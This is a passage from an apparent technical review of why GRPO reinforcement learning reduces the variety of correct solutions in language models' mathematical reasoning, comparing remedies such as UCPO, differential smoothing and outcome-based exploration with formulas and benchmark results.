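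He and colleagues argue that the GRPO objective isn't the source of the bias, because raising a rare proof's probability by 20% contributes as much to the objective as doing the same for a common proof, and takes less probability. They infer that the bias probably comes from the optimiser. The three-answer case supports part of this. With clipping at 0.2, raising A's probability above 0.72 or B's above 0.12 adds nothing to the objective for that batch, so maximising it requires raising both by at least 20%. A single plain-gradient step falls short of this and lowers B's probability.

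Extra passes over the same batch can correct this bias, because A reaches its limit first and more of the remaining update then goes to B. On this account, the bias comes from the path that gradient ascent takes, and would appear even with the simplest optimiser. The toy network isn't evidence for a more specific cause, because it also has a softmax output and none of these experiments compares optimisers.

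Clipping cannot be the original cause of the bias, because the bias appeared in He and colleagues' default run, where clipping was inactive with only one step per batch. Its role with several steps per batch is uncertain. He and colleagues say that likely proofs may reach the clipping limit first, but Hao and colleagues found that most clipping events involve low-probability tokens, which would hold back rare choices. Both could be true, because a likely proof can contain unlikely tokens, but nobody seems to have counted clipping events by the rank of the proof.

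### Uniform-correct training

A remedy can serve as a test if it removes one cause and leaves the others alone. Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, comes close. It keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to the $n$ correct responses in a group but divides it differently:

$$A_i^{\text{UCPO}}=n\,A^+\left(\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_{j}1/\pi(y_j)}\right)$$

The UCPO experiments use $\tau=0.2$, so every correct response keeps at least 80% of its usual advantage, and the rest goes mainly to the least likely correct responses. If a group contains A three times and B once, and A is still six times as likely as B, B's advantage rises by 33% and each A's falls by 11%. Unlike the unlikeliness reward, UCPO never makes the advantage of a correct response negative.

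Long responses differ so much in probability that the formula would give nearly all of the redistributed share to the least likely correct one. In a group with four correct responses, that response would get 1.6 times its usual advantage and the others 0.8 times theirs. Because long responses tend to have low probabilities, the formula may partly reward length.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems, with eight responses per problem, no KL penalty and one update per batch. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 in per cent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The first two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. FGRPO, a method from another team, gives less weight to easy problems.

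| Method | 1.5B distilled | 7B distilled | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
| Entropy-based advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| FGRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 barely changed on the two larger models and fell by 2 points on the smallest. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems. Correct solutions also shared fewer equations. On a scale where 1 means every expression is unique, the average score rose from 0.182 to 0.215 with UCPO but fell to 0.154 with the entropy bonus.

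UCPO's gains support the gradient explanation more than the missing-samples explanation. UCPO changes how much weight each sampled correct response gets, but it cannot help a response that was never sampled. It also works where neither clipping nor a KL penalty is active. But the comparison leaves out the untrained models, so the gains could mean either that UCPO preserves coverage better than GRPO or that it extends coverage.

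FGRPO trains less on easy problems. It doesn't redistribute advantage among the correct responses to a problem, yet it achieved 41% to 74% of UCPO's gain in pass@64. If training less on easy problems helps a model solve others, some of the loss in pass@64 must come from updates on the easy ones, which again implies that problems affect each other through shared weights. This also agrees with the three-answer case, where most of the concentration happened after accuracy passed 90%.

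### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues change the reward. Their basic version gives a correct response

$$r_{\mathrm{DS}}(y)=1-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

and leaves wrong responses at 0. Substituting this into the closed-form optimum shows that the probability of a correct response becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$. When $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$, a ratio of 6 to 1 shrinks to about 2.4 to 1, and when they are equal, all correct responses become equally likely. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the three answers end at 0.645, 0.263 and 0.092, so B more than doubles and the error still shrinks.

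A uniform entropy bonus applies the same correction to wrong responses. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, it helped on Countdown, where puzzles often have several solutions, and hurt on MATH-500. An entropy penalty did the reverse. Rewarding variety only among correct responses is meant to avoid this trade-off. Gai and colleagues report that it improved both pass@1 and pass@k on every model and dataset they tried, with the largest gain being 6.7 percentage points on AIME 2024.

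Gai and colleagues also claim to prove that their method is at least as good as an entropy bonus for both accuracy and variety. As printed, the theorem's second inequality contradicts the claim about variety, because it gives their method the higher normalised variance, which by their definition means less variety. The sign is probably a misprint.

The improvement shows that the imbalance among correct responses matters, but it is little evidence of the cause. The extra reward depends on how rare a response was under the base model, so it would counteract the imbalance whether the gradient, missed samples or shared weights had made it worse. Like UCPO, the extra reward affects only responses already sampled during training.

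### Outcome-based exploration

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) addresses missing samples more directly, by adding a bonus for rarely seen answers. Counting how often each answer has appeared is practical because a mathematics problem has countless possible solutions, but a model usually gives only a few different final answers. The bonus is based on the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule from classical RL. In its common form, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so an answer seen once gets ten times the bonus of one seen 100 times.

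The historical version of the method encourages answers that have been rare throughout training. The batch version encourages different answers within the current group, and gives a better balance between accuracy and variety at test time. Song and colleagues report that the historical bonus improves test pass@k for all $k$, as long as training treats positive and negative exploration signals differently.

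This supports the sampling explanation, because the bonus steers the model towards answers it would otherwise rarely try. It is weaker evidence about why one correct solution displaces another, because if a problem has a single right answer, two correct solutions end in the same outcome and get the same bonus. The bonus should therefore help mainly with problems where the model keeps giving the same wrong answers.

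Song and colleagues also found that a loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. GRPO gets no gradient from a problem while every response to it is wrong, so neither the softmax effect nor missed samples on that problem can reduce variety there. The loss most likely spreads through the weights, which are shared across problems.
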